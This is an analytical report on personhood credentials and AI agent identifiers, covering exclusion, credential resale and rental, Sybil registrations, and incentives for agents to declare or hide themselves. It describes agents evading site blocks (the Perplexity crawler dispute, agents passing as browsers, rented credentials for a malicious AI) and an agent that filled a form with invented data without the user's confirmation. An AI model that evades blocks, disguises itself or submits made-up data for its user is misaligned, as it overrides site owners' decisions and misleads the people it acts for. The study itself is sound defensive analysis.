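Participants most often chose government documents as the basis for a credential, except when the credential was for social media or AI chatbots. For chatbots, they preferred phone numbers, followed by iris scans. Many seem to have cared more about familiarity than about how little a method reveals, so better cryptography alone may not persuade people.

People may also use a credential they don't like. Larkin and DiResta's earlier study of seven national digital identity systems, cited in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (2026), found that people often enrol because they feel they have to.

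## Who is shut out by each design

Pressure to enrol is a much bigger problem for people who can't. A personhood credential shuts out people whom no issuer can verify, perhaps because they have no birth certificate, worn fingerprints, few acquaintances or an old phone. Agent identifiers shut out developers whose agents nobody has approved, along with the people who use those agents. The two groups don't overlap much. A programmer in Lisbon with a passport and a new phone can probably get a personhood credential easily, but websites may turn away the agent she wrote last weekend. A farmer in Niger with no identity papers may not get the credential, but he could still use a big company's approved agent on a borrowed phone.

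### People without documents

Eichholtzer (2026), in the World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, puts the number of people without any ID at about 800 million, roughly one person in ten. Most live in sub-Saharan Africa or in low-income countries. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* notes that more than half are children whose births were never registered. That leaves fewer than 400 million adults who couldn't enrol today because they have no document, but the children will grow up with the same problem unless someone registers them.

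About 80% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have an ID, but in nine countries fewer than 70% do. In Niger, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one. According to Biometric Update, the most common obstacles to getting an ID are cost and travel.

Many people with a paper ID have no ID they can use online. According to Eichholtzer, more than 2.8 billion people, 1.8 billion of them adults, lack access to a government digital ID that works online. In the surveyed countries that offer one, only about 32% of adults told the World Bank they had it, and 23% said they had used it. Some people without a digital ID could enrol using the chip in a passport, so these figures overstate how many people a document-based credential would exclude.

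### Bodies, acquaintances and phones

A biometric issuer can enrol people without identity documents, but it shuts out others. DiResta points out that some people don't have eyes or hands, that manual labour wears fingerprints down, and that face recognition may become less reliable as users age. A biometric system also refuses some people whose scans are good, because it wrongly matches them to someone already enrolled.

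These failures need different remedies. A bricklayer with no readable fingerprints needs another way to enrol, while someone the system has mistaken for another person needs a reviewer who can compare the two. Good privacy protection makes that comparison difficult. World's Orb, for example, keeps no images, so a reviewer would have no picture of the other person.

Vouching works well for people with settled lives, but DiResta warns that it may exclude newcomers, dissidents, isolated people and anyone else without a recognisable network. A refugee who arrived last month may know nobody who already has the credential, and a dissident's neighbours may know her well but be afraid to vouch for her.

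Phones are a further barrier, because the holder needs one to make the proofs whichever root the issuer uses. Biometric Update reports that 1.3 billion adults have no financial account, and that some 900 million of them have a mobile phone, over half of which are smartphones. So about 400 million of these adults have no mobile phone, and up to 450 million have one that probably can't run a credential app. These figures leave out people who have an account but no smartphone.

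Eichholtzer calls this "the smartphone trap" and suggests printed QR codes, SIM-based wallets and cloud wallets as ways around it. Benin's offline ID uses QR codes. A printed code works for an ID that a clerk looks at, but paper can't calculate a per-service pseudonym or a zero-knowledge proof. A cloud wallet could do both, but its operator might then hold the user's secret and be able to work out all her pseudonyms, so the poorest users would get the weakest privacy.

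### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on the effects of making a biometric check compulsory comes from India, where the state of Jharkhand tied subsidised food to Aadhaar, the national biometric ID. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the change in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, using large randomised and natural experiments. A randomised experiment selects who faces the new requirement by chance, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the requirement. A natural experiment uses a change the government made for its own reasons.

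Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. The loss may have been temporary for some, but even a month without subsidised grain is serious for a poor household.

Both fingerprint readers and cancelled ration cards excluded people. Between 2016 and 2018 the state cancelled the cards of what it called "ghost beneficiaries". The Wire reports that the same researchers found that close to 88% of a sample of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

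The economist Drèze and his co-authors called Muralidharan and colleagues' summary of their own results misleading. Part of the dispute concerns "reconciliation", in which the state cut a shop's new grain by the amount it should still have had in stock according to electronic records. Drèze's group argued that reconciliation was short-lived and didn't much change their diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation. The two sides disagree about what the reforms achieved, but neither denies that they hurt people entitled to food.

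The figure of 1.5 to 2 million is a poor guide to how many people a personhood credential would exclude, because logging in to a website differs from collecting rations. World scans an applicant's eyes only at enrolment, so a poor scan doesn't interrupt every later visit. Losing access to a website is also usually less serious than losing food, and a visitor can often use another site, whereas a household in Jharkhand couldn't get its government rations elsewhere.

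But websites could easily repeat the mistake behind the cancelled cards. If a social network deleted every account that hadn't verified by a certain date and reported them all as bots, some would belong to people without a passport. Nobody would find out unless somebody surveyed them, as the researchers did in Jharkhand. Being shut out would also do more harm if banks, employers or public services began to demand the credential. Someone who failed the check at home would have no staff member there to override the result.

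Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar made five policy suggestions based on over a decade of research on biometric checks in Indian social programmes, and the first was to build in safeguards.

### Getting an agent onto an approved list

Suppose Tomas writes an agent to reorder his mother's prescriptions and runs it on his laptop. For the price of a domain name, he can publish a key and sign the agent's requests. But the pharmacy doesn't know his domain, so it or the company that filters its website's traffic may check a list of approved agents.

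Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites according to PPC Land (2026), probably has the most influential list. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself reliably, for example with a signature or a published list of IP addresses, and to behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and not sending requests too fast.

Tomas could meet both conditions, but an earlier version of the rules would have excluded him. Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, and his mother's prescriptions might take a few dozen a month. Cloudflare set the minimum because it needed enough traffic to find the bot in its sampled data, but this meant a developer needed a lot of users before getting the approval that would help attract them.

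Applicants also had trouble fixing a rejected application, because until late August 2026 Cloudflare didn't show them why it had rejected a bot and told them to contact its support staff. Laxman acknowledges in *BotBase for Operators*, the company's announcement of the change, that operators found the process "a black box". They can now see the reason, fix the problem and resubmit. Software does most of the initial checks, because annual submissions of new bots have grown about sevenfold since 2023. The directory describes hundreds of bots, which is very few if many people are going to write their own agents.

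Verification doesn't guarantee access either. Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through, but The Decoder reports that access now depends on a bot's category. For domains that joined on or after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents by default on pages that show ads. PPC Land adds that unverified bots remain blocked by default everywhere, though each site owner can change this. These rules also give operators a reason to hide what their agents are.

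An approved agent can lose its approval because of somebody else's actions. Cloudflare may withdraw approval from a service if an attacker takes over its addresses, and from everything an organisation runs after repeated violations. Websites need that protection, but if thousands of people use agents from one platform, they could all lose access because of something none of them did.

Open-source agents can get approval, depending on where they run. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a class of "signed agents", which act on end users' instructions and whose requests are signed by the hosting platform. One of the first was the open-source agent Goose. An open-source agent run through a listed platform is covered by that platform's signature, but someone who runs the same code at home, perhaps because they don't want a company to see what it does, has to get approval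 separately.

### People who can't easily do without an agent

If a site blocks an agent, most users can do the task themselves. Some disabled people can't, or can only do it with great effort, so blocking their agents has much the same effect as blocking them.

Watson (2025), in *Accessibility and the agentic web*, describes shopping for clothes as a blind person. One British retailer's description of a jumper gave its colour, material, sleeves and neckline, but not its length or whether the knit was ribbed. Watson found out that it was a men's jumper only by using Innosearch, a shopping service whose agent can search for products and fill a basket. Many websites have more basic problems. Deque's *For your business to thrive in the agentic AI era* cites a 2026 survey in which WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, detected accessibility failures on 95.9% of home pages, though some were minor.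 Deque has an interest in the subject because it sells accessibility services.

Evidence on how much agents help is still limited. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a computer-use agent for three weeks and collected 1,258 commands. The best of the five models they tested, GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. The study covered desktop applications rather than websites, and current agents probably do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. In *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026) observed one engineer with low vision. He liked how fluently he could talk to the agent, but it filled in a form on a public administration portal with invented data and didn't ask him to confirm it. Sites can't treat agents as a substitute for accessible pages while agents make mistakes like that, but blocking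 them takes away a tool that some people already find useful.

Users may not know that a site has blocked their agent, because they see only that the task didn't finish. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reach an official service, usually for birth certificates, in 166 countries. In every country, AI models scored higher at describing public services than agents did at reaching one. Bot controls are only one cause of the agents' failures, along with unstable links and script-heavy pages, so the scores don't show how many agents the sites deliberately excluded.

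*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) argues that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. It compares blocking the agent to refusing to deal with a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. The comparison is strong for someone in Watson's position but much weaker for someone who wants to save ten minutes. The paper would still let sites restrict agents to prevent concrete harms, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and in exceptional cases to protect places meant for humans, such as support groups.

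One objection is that a site may forbid a customer to share a login with a friend, so it should be able to forbid an agent too. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something they might otherwise have paid for, but an agent gains nothing for itself. The software does gain nothing, but the company that runs it gains the customer's loyalty and perhaps some of the site's business.

In August 2026, a US appeals court moved toward the users' position by lifting an order that had barred Perplexity from letting people use its browser's agent on Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief supporting that position, explains that the court saw the user, helped by the tool, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The ruling concerns whether Perplexity probably broke computer-intrusion laws.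 It doesn't require Amazon to admit the agent. Such a requirement would take something like the access right in the proposed AI AGENT Act.

### Who decides

Being refused a credential does more damage when there is no other issuer to apply to. DiResta warns of a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few large issuers control access to economic or civic life, for example because a payment platform accepts credentials from only one of them. Governments at least have complaint procedures built up over decades. If a private issuer turns someone away, their only options may be its customer support, arbitration, or another company.

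Critics have similar worries about lists of approved agents. Agent Community described Cloudflare's programme in 2025 as both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. Agent Community promotes its own verification service for agents, but the description seems fair. Cloudflare wants registries that anyone can write and any site can import, creating "an open ecosystem of curators". That would reduce Cloudflare's power if site owners compared curators, but an owner who never opens the settings page leaves the decision to Cloudflare.

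A more basic objection is that no institution should certify personhood. In a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Hardman (2025) objected to the credential's name, though not to the credential itself, because the name encourages the idea that governments or big institutions should attest that someone is a person. He thinks an institution should certify only a person's status in relation to itself. In his view, being a person comes from being human, and the word of other humans "of high reputation" should settle whether someone is a person.

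Hardman is right to object to the name "personhood credential". When an issuer refuses a bricklayer because its scanner can't read his fingerprints, saying he lacks "personhood" is inaccurate and insulting. Hardman's alternative, which relies on reputation, is less convincing. Somebody still has to decide whose reputation is high enough, and a refugee who knows nobody is no better off.

To counter the concentration of power, DiResta proposes having several issuers that use different kinds of proof, with workable ways to appeal and to recover a lost credential. She also recommends human referees for people who don't fit the standard process. These measures would reduce the harm any one institution could do, but they don't answer Hardman's objection of principle, because institutions would still do much of the certifying.

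How much having several issuers helps depends on whether they fail the same people. If three issuers each have to turn away one applicant in ten, and the failures are unrelated, only one person in 1,000 ends up with no credential. If the same people fail all three checks, it is still one in ten. The actual share is probably somewhere in between, because disadvantages tend to go together. In many developing countries, according to the World Bank, about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so a phone-based issuer would miss many of the people that a document-based issuer had already missed. Appeals also have to be open to people who don't have the credential.

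### Which exclusion is easier to repair

The exclusion of agents is easier to fix, because it comes mostly from rules and default settings that people can change. A site owner can admit agents by changing a setting, and Cloudflare made its refusals much easier to contest by redesigning a form. For low-risk visits, a site could drop the approved list. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports that Cloudflare favours letting visitors prove "behavior without proving identity", which would let Tomas's agent in as long as it behaved.

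Changing a system's settings cannot restore a worn fingerprint or register a birth. The number of people without an ID has fallen by about 200 million since 2017, and at that pace everyone would have one in roughly another 30 years.

Incentives also affect who each design shuts out. Issuers of personhood credentials want more members, so they have a reason to accommodate people who are hard to enroll. A shop that sells advertising or has its own agent, however, may prefer to keep other companies' agents out even when admitting them would be easy.

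The quickest way for sites to help people who can't get a personhood credential is to ask for it less often. A forum could let them read freely and post a few times a day without one. That doesn't work for an online vote, because a site that accepts votes without a credential also has to accept them from one person posing as a thousand people.

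## How proofs are sold, lent and faked

One person can pose as a thousand on a site that asks for personhood credentials if they get hold of a thousand credentials. People can cheat either design in three ways. In false enrolment, someone gets a credential or identifier that the issuer shouldn't have granted. In a transfer, a genuine proof passes to someone else through sale, loan or theft. In avoidance, the cheat gets what they want without facing the check.

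| Attack | On a personhood credential | On an agent identifier |
|---|---|---|
| False enrolment | One person enrols several times, or enrols people who don't exist | One operator registers thousands of agents, many of which do nothing |
| Transfer | A real person sells or lends a valid credential | A thief takes an agent's key, or a buyer takes over its identifier |
| Avoidance | The cheat uses sites and features that don't ask for the credential | The operator leaves the label off |

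### Idena's hired members

The most detailed evidence on transfers comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019 and designed to give every member one account, one vote and one share of its rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network until a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens. These ties make their account of its failure more credible, but they also benefit from arguing that other personhood systems have the same problem.

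Idena was good at preventing false enrolment. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle was a set of images that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Because everyone took the test at once, it was hard for one person to take it for several accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes, that a quick person might manage two accounts, or very rarely three. Bots didn't pass the test during the period the researchers studied, but AI has improved greatly since.

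Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up 20% of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money closed the account. The seller, who still knew the secret key, could therefore take the money and leave the buyer without an account.

Operators got around this by paying members to turn up for the puzzles, while keeping control of the accounts and their rewards. One operator admitted finding more than 500 people willing to do this, and another claimed to have more than 1,400 paid accounts. Some members used modified software that hid the account's key from them, so they may not have known there was anything to control. An Egyptian operator shared pictures of children taking part. It is unclear whether anyone paid the children or whether they thought it was a game.

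A round took half an hour at most, and the median reward was $14 per account. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where operators were active. At those rates, an operator could pay someone about $0.36 in Indonesia or $1.09 in Russia for half an hour and keep the rest of the reward.

In March 2021 Idena let members join public pools, hoping to bring these arrangements into the open. An operator could now run a pool without knowing its members' keys, but many operators seem to have had the keys anyway. Ohlhaver and colleagues manually examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that made the same transaction at the same time or one after another, and for earnings that flowed to the operator and didn't come back. All 31 pools showed signs that an outsider held members' keys, though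 the pattern was less clear in two. Payments between pools suggested that the 31 pools had only 23 separate controllers.

In May 2022, 23 controllers ran at least 40% of Idena's accounts and distributed about 48% of its rewards. The three largest ran about 19% of the accounts. The network was small, peaking at 15,778 accounts that April.

The blockchain can't show what the members understood. Some may have knowingly handed their keys to someone they trusted to manage the account. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this was uncommon, because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from its customers, and because two of the largest operators said they paid people to take part. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since satisfied customers would have had no reason to complain. On the other hand, the 40% leaves out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts,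 some of which probably worked the same way. Whether the members consented makes little difference to anyone relying on "one account, one person".

Idena limited the damage to its votes by giving each pool a single vote regardless of size, so pools with more than 15 accounts had about 61% of all accounts but only 2.4% of the voting power. This worked because operators had a financial reason to declare their pools. A website that sees only unlinkable pseudonyms couldn't do the same, because the pseudonyms don't show which ones share a controller. Outsiders would also find it much harder to repeat the study there, because it relied on a public record of every transaction.

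### Humanity Protocol's nine million IDs

Some reported counts of "verified humans" include many accounts that never went through verification. Humanity Protocol, a rival to World, used palm scans to tell people apart, but anyone could create a "Human ID" by linking a cryptocurrency wallet and social media accounts, and leave the scan for later.

In June 2025 Humanity Protocol's founder, Terence Kwok, said in a leaked conversation that there were nine million Human IDs and that "quite a lot" were bots. He later confirmed that just under one million had passed verification, according to DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets*. The company's website was advertising more than six million at the time. DL News first reported that 88% of the users were bots, then corrected this because an unverified ID may belong to a real person who hasn't done the verification scan.

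The bots were after free tokens that Humanity Protocol planned to give away. They hadn't beaten the palm scanner, since users had to pass a scan to unlock such rewards. But another site might accept any Human ID as proof that its holder is human, without checking whether the holder had been scanned. Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol pivots from proof of personhood but sticks with palm biometrics* reports that the company still claimed more than eight million IDs when it dropped proof of personhood as its main aim.

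### The trade in World accounts

People have sold World accounts since at least 2023. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verifications from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that a World ID once sold for $30.

The clearest official account is the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024). It describes three suspected recruiters who got people to sign up for Worldcoin, then paid them cash for their accounts and tokens. Some of the accounts went to two other suspects, who allegedly handled the buying and delivery. Police seized more than 200 phones. They made the arrests in August under a law against unlicensed payment services, and the offence they named does not concern misrepresenting who is a person. In September, police were investigating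 seven people over the trade, according to The Straits Times' *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024).

DL News reported that World paused scanning in Germany in July 2025 after organised groups paid refugees and homeless people in Berlin to scan their eyes and hand over the tokens they earned. In Thailand, the head of the data protection regulator described a scheme that hired people to scan their irises in exchange for coins that others would use, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation*.

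Most of these buyers seem to have wanted World's free cryptocurrency. The reports show that organised groups can find people willing to hand over an account for a modest payment, but not that anyone used the accounts to run bots. If more websites require World ID, an account will become more useful to fraudsters even without the coins.

World's selfie check makes it harder to use a bought account, but it runs on a phone that the buyer may control. World concedes in its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that there is "no absolute assurance" that such a phone is running the right software or that its camera input is genuine.

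Another defence is to let people cancel a credential and get a new one by returning for another scan, so a buyer can't be sure the seller won't take the identity back. Idena's locked earnings worked similarly, but Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that once selling accounts became unattractive, operators started paying people for their time instead.

### Lending a credential to an agent

The central weakness of personhood credentials is that a real person can lend a valid one to an AI agent. Even if enrolment and the cryptography work perfectly, the site receives the same genuine proof from a stranger's agent as from the holder.

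In August 2024, soon after Adler and colleagues published their proposal for personhood credentials (PHCs), Oskar van Deventer of the Dutch research organisation TNO raised the possibility of a "PHC farm" on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. People in such a farm would repeatedly authenticate themselves on behalf of a malicious AI. It would be a modern version of the businesses that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, but without any puzzles to solve.

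Onofri (2024), replying for the consortium's side, separated the granting of a credential from its later use. A visit to a police station might settle whether the right person got the credential, but not who is using it on a phone six months later. He compared this to evidence in court, where showing that a particular computer did something doesn't prove who was sitting at it.

Van Deventer asked whether a limit of, say, two uses an hour and ten a day would help. It would stop one credential from supporting a huge number of sign-ups, but a farm with 1,000 lenders could still make 10,000 a day. The limit would also annoy honest people if many sites asked for the credential. And somebody would have to count each person's uses across all sites, which is difficult if nobody is supposed to be able to link those uses.

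DiResta expects people to rent out their accounts for short periods, as "mules" already do with bank accounts and phone numbers. Renting is less of a commitment than selling, because the holder can get the credential back the same day and may feel they haven't really given anything away.

### What a fake account costs

A simple model shows how much protection a credential gives when people can rent one. Suppose that renting a credential costs p, and that the renter opens k accounts before the credential stops working. Each fake account then costs:

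p / k

If p is $30 and k is 10, each account costs $3. These numbers are only illustrative. The $30 matches the alleged price of a World ID, but that price was for a sale.

Unlinkable pseudonyms make k larger. Suppose Ruth, from the earlier example, rents her credential to a spammer, who uses it to join ten websites. The restaurant review site detects the spam and bans her pseudonym there. The spammer can still use the other nine sites because her pseudonym is different on each, and the issuer can't tell whose credential to cancel.

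If the sites could share bans, and the first ban came after the spammer had joined only two of them, k would be 2 and each account would cost $15. In this example, the feature that stops companies from tracking Ruth also cuts the cost of a fake account to a fifth.

The accounts counted in k are on different sites, however. If each site allows one account per credential, a spammer who wants 1,000 fake reviewers on one restaurant site must rent 1,000 credentials for $30,000. The price per account falls to $3 only if the spammer has a use for the same credentials on nine other sites. A personhood credential therefore protects a small, unusual target, such as a town's online consultation, better than it protects large platforms that all attract the same kinds of fraud.

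Whether $3 is enough to deter abuse depends on what an account is worth to the person buying it. A spammer who earns a few cents per account, and used to pay a fraction of a cent for each solved CAPTCHA, would lose money at that price, but someone running an investment scam that takes $5,000 from each victim could easily pay it.

An issuer can try to make renting credentials more expensive by checking holders more often, so that the renter has to keep paying them. Idena's experience suggests that this helps less than hoped. At Indonesia's median wage, half an hour of work every two weeks comes to about $9 a year. A quick face check takes much less time, although the renter would also have to find the workers and make sure they turned up.

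Legal risk could also raise the price. The Singapore police warned that people who let others use their World accounts would be liable if somebody used the accounts for crime. The warning might deter lenders, at least where the police can find them. But a pseudonym that nobody can trace to Ruth also protects her when she breaks the rules, so she may reasonably conclude the risk is small.

### Borrowed names and stolen keys

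The easiest attack on agent identification is to impersonate a well-known agent, whose operator may then get the blame for any trouble.

Request signing prevents impersonation only if the site checks who signed. A fraudster can buy a domain that closely resembles a real company's and send validly signed requests from it, so the site also has to compare the domain with a list of operators it trusts.

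Stealing an operator's key is harder than borrowing a personhood credential, but the thief gets more from it. The borrower gets the trust placed in one person, while the thief may get the trust placed in a service with a million customers.

In June 2026 attackers stole tokens from Humanity Protocol, an identity company, after a key storage mistake and a malware infection, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol key storage error, malware infection lead to massive token breach*. The Block's *Humanity Protocol repositions toward enterprise AI after $36 million hack, founder says* (2026) reports that the founder doubts the company will get the money back. The attackers took tokens rather than an agent's identity, but an agent's signing key needs the same kind of protection.

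Both designs also rely on digital signatures, so anyone who could forge signatures wouldn't need to steal or rent anything. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This gives issuers and operators good reason to move soon to the post-quantum standards, which are unaffected. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public, so their statement doesn't imply that anyone can now forge a personhood credential or an agent's signature.

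### Registering agents by the thousand

An open registry can fill up with agents that barely exist. The best evidence comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It went live in January 2026 and requires no approval to join. One registry gives each agent a number, and another collects ratings from clients. The standard also provides for a third, which would record independent checks of agents' work.

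*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached their final version.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The third registry wasn't yet running on any of them. The researchers counted an agent as functional only if it had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. They also looked for reviewers who seemed to be working together under many identities.

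| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Functional agents | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of the total, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the chain's agents. BNB Smart Chain had much more even ownership and almost no bulk registration, but few of its agents were functional either. Requiring people to register agents one at a time would therefore not be enough to keep a registry useful.

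Large batches aren't necessarily abusive, because some platforms register agents for their users. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. It is hard to know how many people control those addresses, since one person can have any number of them.

The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can also sell it, and the ratings stay attached to the agent's number. A buyer can therefore acquire a good reputation without having done the work that earned it. The blockchain records the change of owner, but a client has to check for it.

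The ratings are easy to manipulate. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can rate them from another address. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Ratings also have no fixed scale, so one extreme rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single false rating could bring its average down to zero.

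The standard's designers warned that a simple average of all ratings would be vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and they expected others to build services that would work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that those services didn't exist yet. The percentages for BNB Smart Chain come from only 76 reviewers, and reviewers were flagged because their behaviour looked coordinated, which doesn't prove they were dishonest.

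Unreliable ratings become more dangerous when agents act on them without asking anyone. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an agent deciding what to pay based on a seller's score could risk any amount of money, because nothing in the rating system limits the loss. It proposes capping how much honest agents will risk on each part of a trust network. The amount they are willing to risk would then not increase even if a fraudster created a thousand fake agents that all vouched for one another.

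Douceur's argument also applies to agent registries. Unless someone checks newcomers, one operator with 15,000 agents looks the same in the registry as 15,000 operators with one agent each.

### People posing as agents

Humans also pose as AI agents. Some have posted as agents on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and was meant for AI agents, with humans only watching.

It is hard to design a test that keeps people out of a site meant only for AI agents, because a person can pass almost any test an agent can pass by having an agent take it. CAPTCHAs, which are meant to keep machines out, were at least designed around tasks that machines couldn't do. Requiring a signature doesn't help much, because a person who controls an agent's key can sign their own words with it. They can also tell a real agent exactly what to post, and then it isn't obvious that labeling the post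 as the agent's is false.

A person who posts as an "agent" on a site for AI agents can threaten someone or promote a fraudulent investment, then blame the software. Researchers studying how agents behave with each other may also end up studying people's ideas of how agents behave. An "AI agent" label should therefore never count as proof that a human didn't choose the words.

### What a missing label shows

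A valid signature shows whose key signed a message, but a visitor without a label could be either a person or an agent that passes for an ordinary browser.

Like a missing agent identifier, a missing personhood credential doesn't show whether a visitor is human, because many people don't have a credential and others won't want to use theirs. A site can still require the credential from every visitor, though this excludes some real people. It can't require an agent identifier from every visitor, because that would exclude nearly all the humans.

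Cheats therefore have to obtain a proof to beat a personhood check, which takes some money or effort even when a willing lender is easy to find, but they can usually beat a labelling rule by leaving their agents unlabelled. A fraudster might still fake a label to get into a site that welcomes a particular company's agents, and signatures are a good defence against that.

Better detection could make it riskier to hide an agent. A site might notice that a visitor fills in forms too quickly, or visits pages in an order no person would choose. But operators try to avoid leaving such evidence, and a site that mistakes a person for an agent will lock that person out. Without reliable detection, labels mostly identify agents whose operators have some reason to label them.

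## Why operators label their agents or hide them

Operators label their agents when a label gets them better treatment, and hide them when sites treat labelled agents worse than people. A simple model shows what determines whether Larkin, the company with the shopping agent, signs the agent's requests to the shoe shop or lets it pass for a customer using Chrome.

### Declaring and hiding as payoffs

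Let A_d be what access is worth to Larkin if its agent declares itself, and c the cost of declaring, such as looking after the keys. Let A_h be what access is worth if the agent hides successfully. The shop catches a hidden agent with probability q. Larkin then loses the access and pays a penalty F, which could be a fine, a ban or a damaged reputation. Larkin does at least as well by declaring when:

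A_d − c ≥ (1 − q)A_h − qF

Suppose A_h is 10, c is zero, and the shop catches one hidden agent in five. A_d is 4 because the shop slows declared agents down. Hiding is then worth 8 − 0.2F, so the penalty F has to reach 20, twice what Larkin could gain from the visit, before declaring is as good as hiding. If the shop gave declared agents access worth 8, it wouldn't need a penalty.

The table gives the smallest penalty that makes declaring as good as hiding, with A_h still at 10 and c at zero.

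| Chance of being caught | Declared access worth 4 | Declared access worth 6 | Declared access worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 70 | 30 |
| 10% | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

As long as some penalty is needed, raising A_d by 1 lowers the required penalty by 1/q. The reduction is 2 if the shop catches half of all hidden agents and 20 if it catches one in twenty, so access rules matter most where detection is weak. A penalty of 110 may also be more than the operator can pay, and a shop that rarely catches hidden agents will probably have trouble finding their operators too.

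The model leaves out a third option, staying away. If the shop turns away every declared agent, A_d is zero and Larkin gains no more from labeling its agent than from not visiting. With a 20% chance of detection, only a penalty of 40 or more would then keep a hidden agent out. The model also treats each visit separately, but a well-known company caught by one site may lose the trust of many others. Someone running an agent at home has much less reputation to lose.

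### What disclosure costs when the other side is human

When an agent deals with people, A_d depends on how they react to learning that it is a machine. The best-known measurement is Luo, Tong and colleagues' *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker, and varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. Chatbots that didn't disclose this sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

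In the model's terms, if a hidden caller's sales are worth 10, a declared caller's are worth about 2. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to reach 30 to make declaring as profitable as hiding. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and rated it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though the same machine sold well when customers didn't know.

Disclosure later in the call did less damage, so an operator who must disclose has a reason to delay. Walsh's proposed law would prohibit that delay by requiring machines to identify themselves at the start. The effect was also weaker among customers who had used AI before. People are far more used to talking to AI now, so the 2019 figure is a poor estimate of the effect today.

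*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that disclosed using AI in their work, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants trusted them less than those who disclosed nothing, which suggests that disclosure still puts people off. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, so concealment can carry a penalty that no authority has to impose. The experiments measured trust in people who use AI, not purchases from an agent, so they support the direction of Luo and colleagues' result but not its size.

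### Perplexity and the sites that blocked it

Websites can react more sharply than customers, since a site that recognises an agent can block it completely. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of hiding its crawlers from sites that blocked them. According to Neowin's *Perplexity's stealth crawlers exposed in new Cloudflare report*, Cloudflare began investigating after its customers complained that Perplexity was still accessing their content despite their blocks.

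Cloudflare reported that Perplexity's crawler first visited sites under its declared name. When a site blocked that name, requests arrived under a different one and from different networks. Perplexity also ignored robots.txt files or didn't fetch them. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Cloudflare tested for comparison, stopped when a site disallowed crawling.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for somebody else's traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the company's statement that 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it accounted for fewer than 45,000 of BrowserBase's daily requests. It also argued that its requests differed in kind from crawling because its software was fetching pages to answer users' questions. Roger Montti of Search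 Engine Journal thought Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic.

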